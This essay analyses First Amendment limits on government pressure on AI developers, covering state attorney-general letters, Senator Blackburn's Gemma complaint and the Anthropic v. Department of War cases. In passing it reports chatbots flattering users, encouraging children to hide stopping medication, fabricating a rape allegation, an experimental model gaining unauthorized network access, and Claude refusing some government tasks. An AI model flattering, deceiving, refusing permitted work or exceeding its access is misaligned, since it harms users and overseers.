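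Congress could therefore make a real difference by allowing damages suits over federal jawboning. Hines would then not have lost merely because the White House had stopped calling Facebook. She would still have had to prove that an official caused Facebook to restrict her, since Congress can't waive the constitutional standing requirement. Requiring agencies to record and publish their requests to companies would do more to help plaintiffs prove causation. But it would also burden harmless contacts, and an exception for security matters could become a loophole.

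### When the target is an AI developer

In *Murthy*, officials pressed Facebook about posts its users wrote. An official who calls a developer and threatens it over its model's answers is objecting to something the company's own product wrote, so the developer is both the recipient of the threat and, arguably, the speaker. The developer also knows who called, what the official wanted and why it changed the model, which are facts the *Murthy* plaintiffs couldn't prove. Besides coercion, it would still have to show that the First Amendment protects its output or its choices in shaping the model.

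Volokh observes that traditional publishers tend to resist government pressure because their own speech is at stake and they are used to conflict with officials. Social media platforms are easier to pressure. AI developers can make the same legal argument as publishers but may well behave more like platforms. A few companies run the most widely used models, and many of them want government contracts or favorable regulation. Changing one answer may take only a new line in the system instructions, while a lawsuit could cost millions and antagonize an official with power over the company.

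Some companies sue over government pressure. NewsGuard, which rates the credibility of news sites, sued the Federal Trade Commission in February 2026, alleging that the commission was punishing it for its ratings. NewsGuard sells those ratings, so giving in would have damaged its whole business. Anthropic went to court over a contract term that the Department of War wanted removed. A developer has much less reason to fight over how its chatbot describes a governor. When Missouri's attorney general wrote to several companies about chatbot answers, a quiet edit would have been the easiest response.

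If the developer stays silent, its users will struggle to take its place. Suppose a governor's aide calls a developer to complain about its chatbot's answers on the state's prisons, and a month later the answers are more favorable. A prison reform activist who notices the difference would face these problems:

- The change may not be real. Models often answer the same question differently each time, so two saved conversations prove very little. The activist would need many answers to the same questions from before and after the call.
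- The developer may have had its own reasons. It might have released a new model, added newer data or corrected an error. Rosado could show that Facebook had reviewed her group and approved it, but a developer rarely reviews a particular answer, and it doesn't notify users when the answer changes.
- The activist probably doesn't know about the call. Unless the aide boasts about it or someone leaks it, there is no official to name in the lawsuit.
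- An injunction may come too late. If the developer edited its system instructions, it can reverse the edit in minutes. If it retrained the model, the new answers will continue after the governor's office stops calling, and an order against the aide won't bring back the old weights.

The activist also has a difficulty that Rosado did not, because she is mainly complaining about what she was unable to read, whereas Facebook had removed Rosado's own group. She could invoke her right to receive information, but *Murthy* makes it a weak basis for standing. She does have a closer connection to the speech than the *Murthy* plaintiffs had to other people's posts, because she asked the question and received the altered answer. No court has decided whether that connection is enough for standing.

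Developers could make such cases easier to prove by publishing their system instructions and training constitutions with a dated record of changes. If a developer had a written policy of describing prison conditions bluntly and dropped it two days after the aide's call, the activist would have something close to Rosado's evidence. The record could also protect officials from false accusations by showing that the developer changed its policy before anyone called.

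## Letters from officials demanding different chatbot answers

On July 9, 2025, Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's attorney general, sent letters to Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI about how chatbots had ranked Donald Trump. A conservative advocacy group had asked six chatbots to rank the last five presidents from best to worst on antisemitism. In the letter to Microsoft, Bailey (2025) complained that three of the chatbots had put Trump last and one had refused to answer. He thought this was plainly wrong because Trump had moved the American embassy to Jerusalem, signed the Abraham Accords and has Jewish relatives. According to JTA's *Missouri's top lawyer threatens tech companies*, the chatbots' explanations mentioned "shylock", an antisemitic slur, and Nick Fuentes, a white nationalist who dined with Trump in 2022.

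### What Missouri asked for

Bailey did not directly tell the companies to change the ranking. He gave them about 30 days to provide:

- an answer on whether they had ever designed their algorithms to disfavor people because of their politics;
- an answer on whether they had reason to believe the algorithms did this in practice;
- all documents about using the AI system to suppress or demote any input in order to produce a "deliberately curated response";
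- all documents about the training data, weighting and design decisions behind Trump's ranking.

Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* pointed out that the third request could cover nearly every document about training.

Bailey based his demands on the Missouri Merchandising Practices Act, a consumer-protection law against false advertising and other deceptive practices. He argued that the companies present their chatbots as neutral sources of fact, so a biased answer deceives customers. He also suggested that a company might lose its "safe harbor" under Section 230 if its chatbot gave biased answers.

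The consumer-protection theory could work if a developer advertised a chatbot as politically neutral while secretly instructing it to rank Republicans last, because a state can punish false advertising. But Bailey did not quote any advertisement in which Microsoft promised neutrality. And as Brown (2025) argued in *Missouri Harasses AI Companies Over Chatbots Dissing Glorious Leader Trump*, a ranking from best to worst cannot be true or false, because it depends on the ranker's values. The embassy move and the dinner with Fuentes both happened, but people disagree about how much each should count.

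Brown also explained that the hint about Section 230 was wrong because the statute's protection for users' posts does not depend on neutrality. If a chatbot's answer is the company's own content, Section 230 may not cover it even if it is balanced. Losing the immunity would matter only if the answer broke some other law.

Bailey may have accused Microsoft over an answer its chatbot never gave. He told the company that Copilot was one of the three chatbots that ranked Trump last, but the Missouri Attorney General's press release, *Attorney General Bailey Fights To Expose Big Tech Censorship Of President Trump*, named the three as ChatGPT, Meta AI and Gemini.

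### How coercive the letters were

Platformer asked two First Amendment scholars about the letters. Lakier said that Bailey's power to enforce consumer-protection law did not entitle him to threaten an investigation in order to change how chatbots rank Trump. Evelyn Douek of Stanford Law School called the fraud theory "so performatively ridiculous that calling a lawyer is almost a mistake".

The four factors from *Vullo* mostly support them:

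- Tone: mixed. Bailey asked for "voluntary compliance" and let the companies say if they needed more time. But his press release called the same letters a "formal demand" and promised to "aggressively push back". A court would probably read the two together.
- Regulatory power: strong. Missouri's attorney general can investigate and sue companies under the statute Bailey cited, although he has no control over Section 230.
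- How the recipients understood the letters: unknown. None of the companies has said. The nearest evidence comes from lawyers who advise businesses. Singer, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *State AGs, and Mark Twain, Hold Companies Accountable for AI Use*, discussed the letters alongside a lender's $2.5 million settlement with Massachusetts and told readers to expect more enforcement.
- Consequences: implied but fairly clear. Bailey said the chatbots' answers "may very well violate Missouri law", though he did not say he would sue.

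A company that sued would therefore have had a good chance of showing coercion. Missouri's best defense would have been that it only wanted information, but Bailey had publicly described his purpose as fighting "censorship targeted at our President", so the state would have found it hard to argue that he didn't mind what the chatbots said about Trump. The company would also have needed a court to treat the ranking as protected speech.

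No one sued, and Bailey has since left office, according to FIRE's *Why we shouldn't let the government hit mute on AI speech*. FIRE thinks the letter "no doubt" put considerable pressure on OpenAI to revise ChatGPT's answers, but gives no evidence that OpenAI did so. OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft declined to comment to Platformer or did not respond. Douek suspected that winning in court wasn't the point. Internal emails can embarrass a company into changing its policies, and many companies would rather appease an official than fight.

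Missouri was also the lead plaintiff in *Murthy*. The state's 2023 complaint, quoted by Kazaryan and Haek of The Future of Free Speech, accused federal officials of using "threats of adverse government action" to make platforms censor disfavored views. Bailey cited that lawsuit in his letter to Microsoft as a reason to distrust chatbots. A private company is not censoring anyone in the First Amendment sense when its chatbot ranks a president last, though Bailey apparently saw both disputes as fights against censorship.

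### The joint letter on flattery and delusion

Five months later, a much larger group of officials asked for much bigger changes. On December 9, 2025, 42 state attorneys general (2025), including several from U.S. territories and the District of Columbia, wrote to 13 companies about "sycophantic" and "delusional" replies. Sycophantic replies aim only to win the user's approval, for example by flattering people or encouraging their anger. The attorneys general linked such replies to several deaths, including Sewell Setzer's, and to hospitalizations for psychosis. They also described chatbots that pursued romances with children, and one that told a child who had stopped taking psychiatric medication how to hide this from their parents.

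The attorneys general blamed part of the problem on training. When a developer rewards a model for answers that people rate highly, the model can learn to agree with users instead of telling them the truth. The attorneys general cited OpenAI's own account of how giving too much weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can have this effect.

They asked the companies to commit to 16 changes by January 16, 2026, including:

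- safety tests before release, and a recall if the company can't stop dangerous replies;
- a permanent warning on the screen where users type;
- outside audits that regulators can review;
- notices to users who have seen a potentially harmful reply;
- safeguards against replies that encourage children to use drugs, harm themselves or keep secrets from their parents.

Republicans and Democrats led the effort together, and Missouri's attorney general was a signatory, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025).

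This letter was more coercive than Bailey's under the *Vullo* factors. The attorneys general "insist[ed]" on action and set a deadline. They warned that companies without adequate safeguards might be breaking laws on defective products, deceptive practices and children's privacy, and that developers might be criminally accountable for some conversations. Inside Investigator's *Tong, 41 other AGs turn to AI execs* described this as a threat of civil and criminal prosecution. None of the 13 companies appears to have published a reply or gone to court over the letter.

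The attorneys general had a stronger legal basis for their requests about crime and child safety than Bailey had for his. But they defined a "delusional" output as one that is "either false or likely to mislead the user". This definition is very broad because it covers any false statement, and the First Amendment protects many false statements. It would include a wrong date for a battle and, by Bailey's reasoning, an answer that ranks Trump last.

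### Senator Blackburn and Gemma

Someone asked Gemma, a small Google model with downloadable weights, whether anyone had accused Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, of rape. Gemma generated a false story about misconduct during a campaign, with made-up links to news articles. Blackburn (2025) wrote to Google's chief executive on October 30, 2025, the day after she attended a Senate hearing on how the government "Jawboned Big Tech Into Silencing Americans". She called the story defamation, and her main demand was "Shut it down until you can control it." She also asked how Google would remove the story and prevent others like it, accused Google's models of a consistent bias against conservatives, and asked what the company was doing about that bias.

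Within days, Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, a website where developers try out its models, and said it had never meant Gemma for general factual questions, according to TechRadar's *Google shutters developer-only Gemma AI model*. Senator Blackburn took credit, writing on X that Google had reportedly done this "after I demanded" it, as WTMA reported. In *Google Pulls Gemma from AI Studio* (2025), her office accused Google of a long history of smearing conservatives.

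Google also told Blackburn in writing that all language models sometimes make up facts. Blackburn (2025) rejected this explanation in a second letter on November 19. Google's main model, Gemini, did not invent an allegation when asked the same question, so she reasoned that Google knew how to prevent the problem and had released Gemma without the necessary safeguards. She also objected that developers still had access to Gemma. This time she told Google to shut down its "AI models", not just Gemma.

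Senator Blackburn's complaint about defamation was much stronger than her complaint about bias. The Center for Data Innovation's *What Senator Blackburn Gets Wrong About Google's AI* (2025) reports that Gemma gave nearly identical answers when asked the same question about several Democratic senators. This is good evidence against partisan targeting, but it also means Gemma was inventing serious accusations about politicians in both parties.

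The timing and Blackburn's claim of credit are the kind of evidence that helped the plaintiffs in *Rosado v. Bondi*. Proving coercion would be harder, because a single senator can't fine or prosecute a company. In *Kennedy v. Warren* (2023), the Ninth Circuit refused to block a letter in which Senator Elizabeth Warren criticized Amazon for promoting a book of COVID-19 misinformation, partly because she had no power to punish Amazon on her own. Blackburn could ask hostile questions at hearings and propose legislation, but Google could have refused her demand without breaking any law.

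Someone whom a chatbot defames can sue without a senator's help. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist whom Blackburn mentioned in her letter, sued Google over false statements by its AI products. On July 24, 2026, a Delaware Superior Court judge refused to dismiss the case, *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026). Starbuck alleges, among other things, that Google's Bard chatbot spread false accusations of sexual assault against him, and the judge said his allegations opened "a new frontier for defamation law", Claims Journal (2026) reported. The court will now examine particular statements under established rules, and Starbuck can win without any order to shut down a model.

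### The White House commitments

The Biden White House took a friendlier approach. On July 21, 2023, it announced that seven AI companies had agreed to eight voluntary commitments, which it published as *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The companies promised to test new models for dangers such as help with biological weapons, protect unreleased weights from theft, and develop ways to mark AI-generated images and audio. They also promised to report publicly on their models' limits and to prioritize research on avoiding "harmful bias and discrimination". Eight more companies joined that September.

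When he announced the first group of companies, Biden (2023) thanked their leaders and said that managing AI's risks would require "some new laws, regulations, and oversight" (*Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence*). The commitments were "only a first step" toward binding obligations, and the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called them a bridge to government action.

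*Censorship's Next Frontier*, a report published by the House Judiciary Committee's staff in December 2024, accused the federal government of trying to control AI in order to suppress speech. The following March the committee's Republican chairman, Jim Jordan, asked 16 companies for all their communications with the Biden administration about content moderation. According to the Benton Institute's *Chairman Jordan Seeks Documents About Biden-Harris Censorship Pressure on Artificial Intelligence Companies*, he wanted to know how far the executive branch had "coerced or colluded" with them. The 16 were the 15 companies that made the commitments in 2023 and Apple, which joined in 2024.

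The best argument for Jordan's position is that "bias" is a contested political term, so a company that expects regulation might make its chatbot more progressive to please the administration, even if no official asks for a particular answer. But the commitments on bias concerned testing, reporting and research, and none set out what a model should say about any subject. Predicting new laws is also an ordinary part of a president's job. The text of the commitments gives little support to a charge of coercion, though private messages could give more.

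Jordan's inquiry also put pressure on developers. Douek told Platformer that Jordan had spent years using internal documents to shame companies into changing their policies.

| Episode | Demand | Power behind it | Company response | Lawsuit over the pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missouri's attorney general, July 2025 | Explanations and documents about Trump's ranking | Consumer-protection law | No public answer | None |
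| 42 attorneys general, December 2025 | 16 safety changes | Civil and criminal laws | No public answer | None reported |
| Senator Blackburn, October–November 2025 | Fix the false answers or shut down the models | Hearings and legislation, but no enforcement power | Google removed Gemma from AI Studio | None reported |
| Biden White House, 2023 | Eight commitments on testing, security and trust | Executive action and proposed laws | 15 companies agreed in 2023 | None reported |

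### When a legal warning becomes a threat

An attorney general has to be able to tell a company that it may be breaking the law. A warning gives the company a chance to fix the problem before anyone sues, and a rule against warnings would lead to more lawsuits. So the letters from Bailey and the 42 attorneys general can't be unconstitutional merely because they mentioned legal consequences.

One way to tell a consumer-protection warning from an attempt to punish an opinion is to ask what would satisfy the official. If Microsoft had advertised Copilot as neutral, it could comply with a law against false advertising by withdrawing the claim and leaving the ranking alone. Bailey's press release strongly suggests that he would have been satisfied only if Trump moved up the list, which would mean he was using the statute to punish an opinion.

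It also matters whether the official would have objected to the opposite answer. It's hard to imagine Bailey investigating chatbots for ranking Joe Biden last. Platformer noted that he had not written to xAI, although its chatbot had recently called itself "MechaHitler". One omission proves little, since officials can't pursue every violation. But Bailey said he was worried about antisemitism, and ignoring such an obvious example makes it look as if he cared more about Trump's ranking.

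Some of the joint letter's requests do much better on both questions. A company could stop its chatbot from encouraging children to harm themselves without changing what it tells adults about politics. The attorneys general would presumably object to a chatbot that encouraged self-harm whatever political views it expressed. The requests about false statements are more worrying, because a company would have to guess which of its model's answers officials consider false.

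### Whether safety requests deserve more room

Many people would give officials more freedom to ask for safety measures than for political changes. A child who follows a chatbot's advice to stop taking medication can be badly hurt, while a user who reads an unfair ranking can disagree with it. Officials may also need to act before a legislature can pass a law. And because the attorneys general came from both parties, they were less likely to be trying to help one side.

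FIRE responds that free expression "shouldn't rise and fall with the party in power". Officials can describe almost any demand as a safety measure. The Biden officials who pressed Facebook about vaccine posts believed that misinformation was killing people, but Missouri considered their conduct an attack on free speech. If courts relaxed the rule against coercion whenever officials cited safety, the next administration could decide that criticism of the police or the military was unsafe.

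The better view is that the same rule should apply to letters about safety and letters about political answers, though safety requests will often pass it more easily. A state could probably pass a narrow law against chatbots encouraging children to harm themselves and, once the law exists, warn companies about it. It could not pass a law requiring chatbots to rank Trump higher, so under *Vullo* it can't get the same result with a threatening letter.

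Some safety requests barely involve speech. Fifteen state attorneys general (2026), including Missouri's, wrote to OpenAI in August 2026 after one of its experimental models gained unauthorized access to several computer networks. A demand that OpenAI prevent such access concerns what its models do, so the First Amendment is unlikely to bar it, even if it is sternly worded.

Applying one rule is difficult because officials who send a letter avoid the tests a statute would face. A legislature that required all 16 of the December changes would have to defend each one in court, with evidence that it addressed a real harm. The attorneys general could ask for all 16 without defending any of them, and a company that agreed would lose the chance to find out which requests a state could have enforced. FIRE has proposed the SMART Act, which would require federal officials to disclose their communications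 with chatbot companies about moderating content. It would not cover state attorneys general, though FIRE suggests that states could pass similar laws.

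## Anthropic v. Department of War: two courts on a refused contract term

Most of the companies that received those letters stayed quiet. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, sued when the Trump administration cut it off as a supplier in early 2026. One court has since found that officials were punishing the company for criticizing them in public, while another found that they were responding to its refusal to accept a contract term. The difference matters because the government was Anthropic's customer, and a customer can normally stop buying from a supplier whose terms it dislikes.

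### The demand and the deadline

The Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, had a good relationship with Anthropic until the end of 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, that the Department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and that in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. The Department used Claude Gov, a version for national security work. Anthropic's usage policy for the Department allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These restrictions existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't see what the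 Department asked Claude to do and had no technical way to enforce the policy.

In fall 2025 the Department told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and let the military use Claude for "all lawful uses". In January, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put a similar term in every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended them by arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law did not anticipate how much surveillance AI makes possible.

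The Department thought that Congress and military commanders, not a software supplier, should decide which missions are acceptable. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Department, said Anthropic's leaders told him in December that the Department would have to call them in real time if it needed an exception. If his account is right, the military's objection is understandable.

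On February 24, 2026, Hegseth met Amodei. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the term. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the Department, the Department's partners or any other agency. Or he might force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions by invoking the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president make companies put defense orders first.

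Amodei publicly refused on February 26, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The government then took three measures:

- On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for departments such as Hegseth's to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the transition.
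- About an hour later, Hegseth directed the Department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He also declared that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.
- On March 3, Hegseth signed the formal designation, relying on a four-page memo that Michael had written the day before.

The first two measures reached far beyond weapons and surveillance. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) temporarily blocked them in March, noting that under them the National Endowment for the Arts could not use Claude to design its website, and a company with a Claude-powered customer service chatbot could not be a defense contractor.

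### Why there are two cases

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two statutes at about the same time, and Congress gave different courts the power to review them.

| | California case | D.C. case |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, enacted in 2010 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, enacted in 2018 |
| Risk it covers | Sabotage or subversion by "an adversary" | Sabotage or manipulation by "any person" |
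| Where a company can sue | An ordinary federal trial court | Only the D.C. Circuit |
| What the court reviewed | The § 3252 designation and the orders of February 27 | The § 4713 designation |
| Ruling on speech | August 27: unlawful retaliation | September 25: no retaliation |

Anthropic filed both cases on March 9. On March 26, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco issued a preliminary injunction against all the measures before her. On April 8, the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the other designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court was unwilling to manage the military's choice of AI supplier during an active conflict in order to spare "a single private company" a financial loss.

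MeriTalk explained in April that the combined effect was to bar Anthropic from Department contracts but let it work for other agencies, while defense contractors could use Claude for anything except their Pentagon work. On June 3 the Department reconsidered and reaffirmed its decision. Anthropic then filed a second petition to protect its position (Foretek, 2026, *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*), and the D.C. Circuit combined it with the first.

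### The three parts of a retaliation claim

To win a retaliation claim, a plaintiff has to show three things:

1. It engaged in protected speech.
2. The government did something harmful enough to count. In the Ninth Circuit, this means something that would discourage an ordinary person from continuing to speak.
3. The speech caused the government's action.

Both courts thought Anthropic had proved the first two. In California, the Justice Department argued that the dispute was only a contract negotiation and involved no speech. Lin replied that *Vullo* had rejected the idea that officials can avoid the First Amendment by targeting business relationships. She also cited *Janus v. AFSCME* (2018), in which the Supreme Court recognized that negotiations between a union and a government can raise matters of great public concern. The D.C. Circuit majority accepted that the First Amendment "squarely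 protects" Anthropic's advocacy on the safe use of AI.

The courts approached the remaining issue, causation, somewhat differently. Under Lin's test, once Anthropic had shown that its speech was a "substantial motivating factor", the government had to prove it would have acted the same way without the speech. The D.C. Circuit majority required Anthropic to prove that its speech caused the exclusion. When a company refuses a contract term and criticizes the customer in the same statement, the result may depend on which side has to prove whether the refusal or the criticism caused the customer's response.

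### Why Judge Lin found that criticism was the motive

Lin relied first on what the officials wrote. Hegseth accused Anthropic of "sanctimonious rhetoric", "corporate virtue-signaling" and "a master class in arrogance". Trump called it a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY". Michael's memo, which was supposed to be a technical assessment, said Anthropic had become a greater risk partly because it was engaging "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press".

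Lin then looked at the timing. The Department had accepted the two restrictions for about two years while praising Claude, and the private negotiations had been respectful. The record contains no mention of a supply chain risk before the dispute reached the news. Officials announced the punishment on social media the day after Amodei's public statement, before they had begun the formal process. Lin thought this made little sense except as an attempt to make a public example of the company.

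Officials also behaved as if they did not fear sabotage. On March 4, a day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos, which some agencies reportedly began to use.

The threat to use the Defense Production Act seemed to Lin to point the same way, since it would have meant treating Anthropic as essential to national security. Some senators had made a similar complaint in March, calling the government's position "incoherent and extreme", according to Venable's *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* (2026). But the two threats are less contradictory than they look. If the Department wanted Claude but objected to Anthropic's control over how it was used, it could solve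 the problem by either overriding Anthropic or dropping it. The threats are inconsistent only with the claim that Anthropic might sabotage its own model, a claim the designation required.

The government argued that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the term without speaking publicly, and that it would not have kept negotiating if its motive had been to punish speech. Lin concluded that officials were still trying to reach a deal in private while publicly punishing the company for its criticism.

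One of Lin's reasons is weak. In a court filing, the government said it feared that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model regardless of its contract. Lin took this as a concession that accepting the term on February 27 would not have saved the company from the designation. But by her own account of the February 24 meeting, Hegseth threatened the designation only if Anthropic refused, so he would presumably have dropped the threat if Amodei had signed.

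Her point about the breadth of the measures is much harder to answer. A refused contract term explains why a customer would stop buying, but not why it would forbid unrelated companies to buy. The Justice Department conceded that no statute authorized Hegseth's order to contractors, and asked Lin to assume he had not meant it literally.

### Why the D.C. Circuit found that the contract was the cause

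Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, relied on a longer timeline in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), in a part of the opinion that Reason reprints. Anthropic had called for limits on AI since its founding, and the Department responded by giving it contracts. In January 2026 Amodei published a long essay that urged democracies to restrict AI weapons, and the Department kept negotiating. It acted only after the company refused the term by the deadline. The majority concluded that the refusal caused the Department to act.

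Katsas gave Hegseth's insults little weight, writing that such rhetoric "seldom provides a sound basis" for judging whether the executive acted lawfully. He also thought the post was mainly about the contract. Hegseth had called Anthropic's behavior a textbook case of "how not to do business" with the Pentagon, demanded "full, unrestricted access" for lawful purposes, and objected to a private "veto power" over military operations. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) shows that the court's April order had already identified Anthropic's refusal as the reason for the designation.

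This timeline is good evidence that the Department did not punish Anthropic for its general views on AI safety, which the Department had tolerated for years. It is much weaker evidence that the company was not punished for criticizing the Department's demand. Amodei refused the term and publicly explained his objections in the same statement on February 26, so the order of events can't show whether the refusal or the criticism provoked Hegseth.

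Michael's memo gives some support to both courts. It lists four reasons why the risk from Anthropic had grown:

- The company insisted on terms stricter than the law.
- It sought what Michael called an approval role in operations.
- It became hostile in the press.
- Its leadership questioned the use of Claude in an ongoing military operation.

The first two are mostly about the contract, and the third is clearly about public speech. The fourth could be either, depending on what was said and why. Lin probably overstated the point when she wrote that the memo based the increased risk "principally" on publicity. But the memo does mention the press, which makes it harder for the government to argue that speech played no part.

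The two rulings conflict only in part. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the decision to keep Claude out of the Department's own supply chain, while Lin also reviewed a ban across the whole government and an order to private contractors. The conflict is over the designations themselves. Hegseth made both at about the same time and for largely the same reasons, but the courts reached opposite findings on whether he was punishing speech.

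Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented in the D.C. Circuit. She concluded that the statute did not authorize the action against Anthropic, so she did not reach the First Amendment retaliation claim.

### Pickering and the government as a customer

Public employees have less freedom to criticize the government than other citizens, because a government has to be able to run its offices. The Supreme Court set out the rule in *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968), after a school board fired a teacher for criticizing its finances in a letter to a newspaper. A court first asks whether the employee spoke on a matter of public concern. If so, it weighs the employee's interest in speaking against the government's interest in working efficiently. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), the Court applied the same test to independent contractors. Umbehr hauled trash for a Kansas county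 and lost his contract after criticizing its commissioners.

The Justice Department wanted Lin to apply *Pickering* because it gives more weight to the government's reasons. She refused because the rule covers what an employer or customer does, such as ending a contract or declining to award one. A customer cannot bar a company from every federal agency forever or forbid other businesses to deal with it. Lin considered these to be acts of a government regulating the public, so she applied the ordinary retaliation test. The government's lawyer conceded at the hearing that *Pickering* does not cover actions beyond keeping or ending a contract.

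Lin added that Anthropic would also win under *Pickering*. The government argued that a company's complaints about its own contract are not a matter of public concern. Lin replied that Anthropic was discussing how far the government should go in using advanced AI, which matters well beyond one contract. To outweigh Anthropic's interest in speaking, the government cited its loss of trust in the company, which it said created a risk that Anthropic would interfere with military operations. Lin accepted that national security is a weighty interest but found that the measures went much further than the risk could justify, because they covered agencies with no military role.

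Lin also asked the government's lawyer whether officials could end a contract solely to stop someone from criticizing the President. The lawyer would not answer yes or no, though Lin thought the question was already settled law.

If the Department had let its agreement with Anthropic lapse, *Pickering* would have applied, and the government would have had a much better chance of winning. Lin's ruling leaves the Department free to stop using Claude and move to another developer, as long as it follows the ordinary rules. Because a quiet decision not to renew is much harder to challenge than an angry post, a company that depends on government contracts still takes a risk when it criticizes the government.

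The D.C. Circuit did not need to balance anything because it found that speech was not the cause. The majority thought the Department could drop a supplier it considered a security risk. Lin would agree with much of that, since she also thought the Department could stop buying from Anthropic, but she objected to how it did so.

### Trained-in restrictions as a security risk

The D.C. Circuit majority treated the way Anthropic trains Claude as evidence for the government. It explained that Anthropic tries to build safety into the model itself, partly by training it to follow a constitution. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, had told the court that this training makes Claude respect values such as privacy and political freedom. Amodei had written that it gives Claude an "identity, character, values, and personality".

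The majority saw "ample support" for finding a risk under the statute because, in its view, the Department could not be sure that Claude would do what the Department needed. The majority reasoned that Anthropic admits encoding restrictions on what Claude will do, and that these had stopped Claude from performing tasks for government users more than once. It also cited a disagreement between the company and the Department over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas military operation.

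Lin had examined similar incidents and thought they showed very little. Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but the agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. An Anthropic executive had asked a software vendor about Claude's role in the military operation, but the company did nothing to stop that use, and Amodei told the Department he had no objection to it.

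Lin also found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot change or shut down a model once the Department has installed it, and that the Department tests each new version before using it. The government had first warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off during an operation, but later dropped this claim and argued that the company could "poison" a future version.

The courts disagreed partly because the statutes they applied are worded differently. Lin read § 3252 as a law about secret sabotage by an adversary, and a company that publicly insists on a contract term is not acting secretly. The statute before the D.C. Circuit covers manipulation by "any person", so the government did not have to show that Anthropic was an adversary.

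The government also has a reasonable argument that does not depend on Anthropic acting in bad faith. A soldier whose software refuses a request at the wrong moment is in danger whether the refusal comes from sabotage or from a well-meant safety rule. Testing can reduce that risk, but it can't cover every situation in a war. At the May argument, Katsas worried that "the model is still unpredictable" and Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

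But this concern applies to every advanced model. The government conceded in California that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model, and said that a lack of trust set Anthropic apart. Other developers also train their models to refuse some requests. If trained-in refusals and a contract dispute are enough to justify exclusion, the Department could probably exclude any of them.

A detailed training constitution helps a developer claim editorial discretion, but when the customer is the military, the government can cite the same document as evidence that the model might not follow orders. Developers may therefore make separate government versions with fewer trained-in refusals.

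### The rehearing petition and the paused appeal

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) summarizes its four arguments:

- The majority's reading of the statute gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or a bad motive.
- Hegseth skipped the advance notice that Congress requires by asserting urgency in a single sentence.
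- The Constitution also required notice and a chance to respond. Anthropic says it received less protection than alleged foreign terrorist organizations do.
- The majority found no retaliatory motive despite the Department's own words, and its ruling conflicts with Lin's.

As of November 20, the court had not decided whether to grant the petition. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicts that it will, citing three important cases since 2018 in which the court overturned a decision that favored the executive. If the court rehears the case, it could adopt Henderson's view of the statute and rule for Anthropic without deciding anything about speech.

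The government had also appealed Lin's March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, which paused the appeal at both sides' request until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Lin's August decision has largely superseded that injunction, and Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal the new decision too. If the Ninth Circuit ruled that the designation was retaliation, two federal appeals courts would be in conflict over nearly the same facts, making Supreme Court review more likely.

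### Would removing safeguards be compelled speech?

Neither court had to decide whether the government can force a developer to remove its safeguards. Lin did not rule on Anthropic's separate claims of content and viewpoint discrimination, and the D.C. Circuit majority treated the Department's demand as an ordinary contract term.

Katsas distinguished Anthropic's advocacy, which the First Amendment protects, from its refusal to sign. Treating a developer's safeguards as protected expression could undermine the majority's reasoning, because refusing to remove them would then be a refusal to change the developer's speech. Punishing the company for that refusal would raise a First Amendment problem even if nobody at the Department objected to what Amodei told the press.

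Several groups made this argument in friend-of-the-court briefs, which outsiders file to advise a court. FIRE (2026), in a joint brief with the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), the Cato Institute and others, argued that people at Anthropic designed Claude and wrote its usage policy to express the company's values and its judgments about safety. It argued that the Pentagon was trying to change what Claude can be made to "say, analyze, and refuse". EFF says the issue is whether the government may coerce a private company into rewriting its code.

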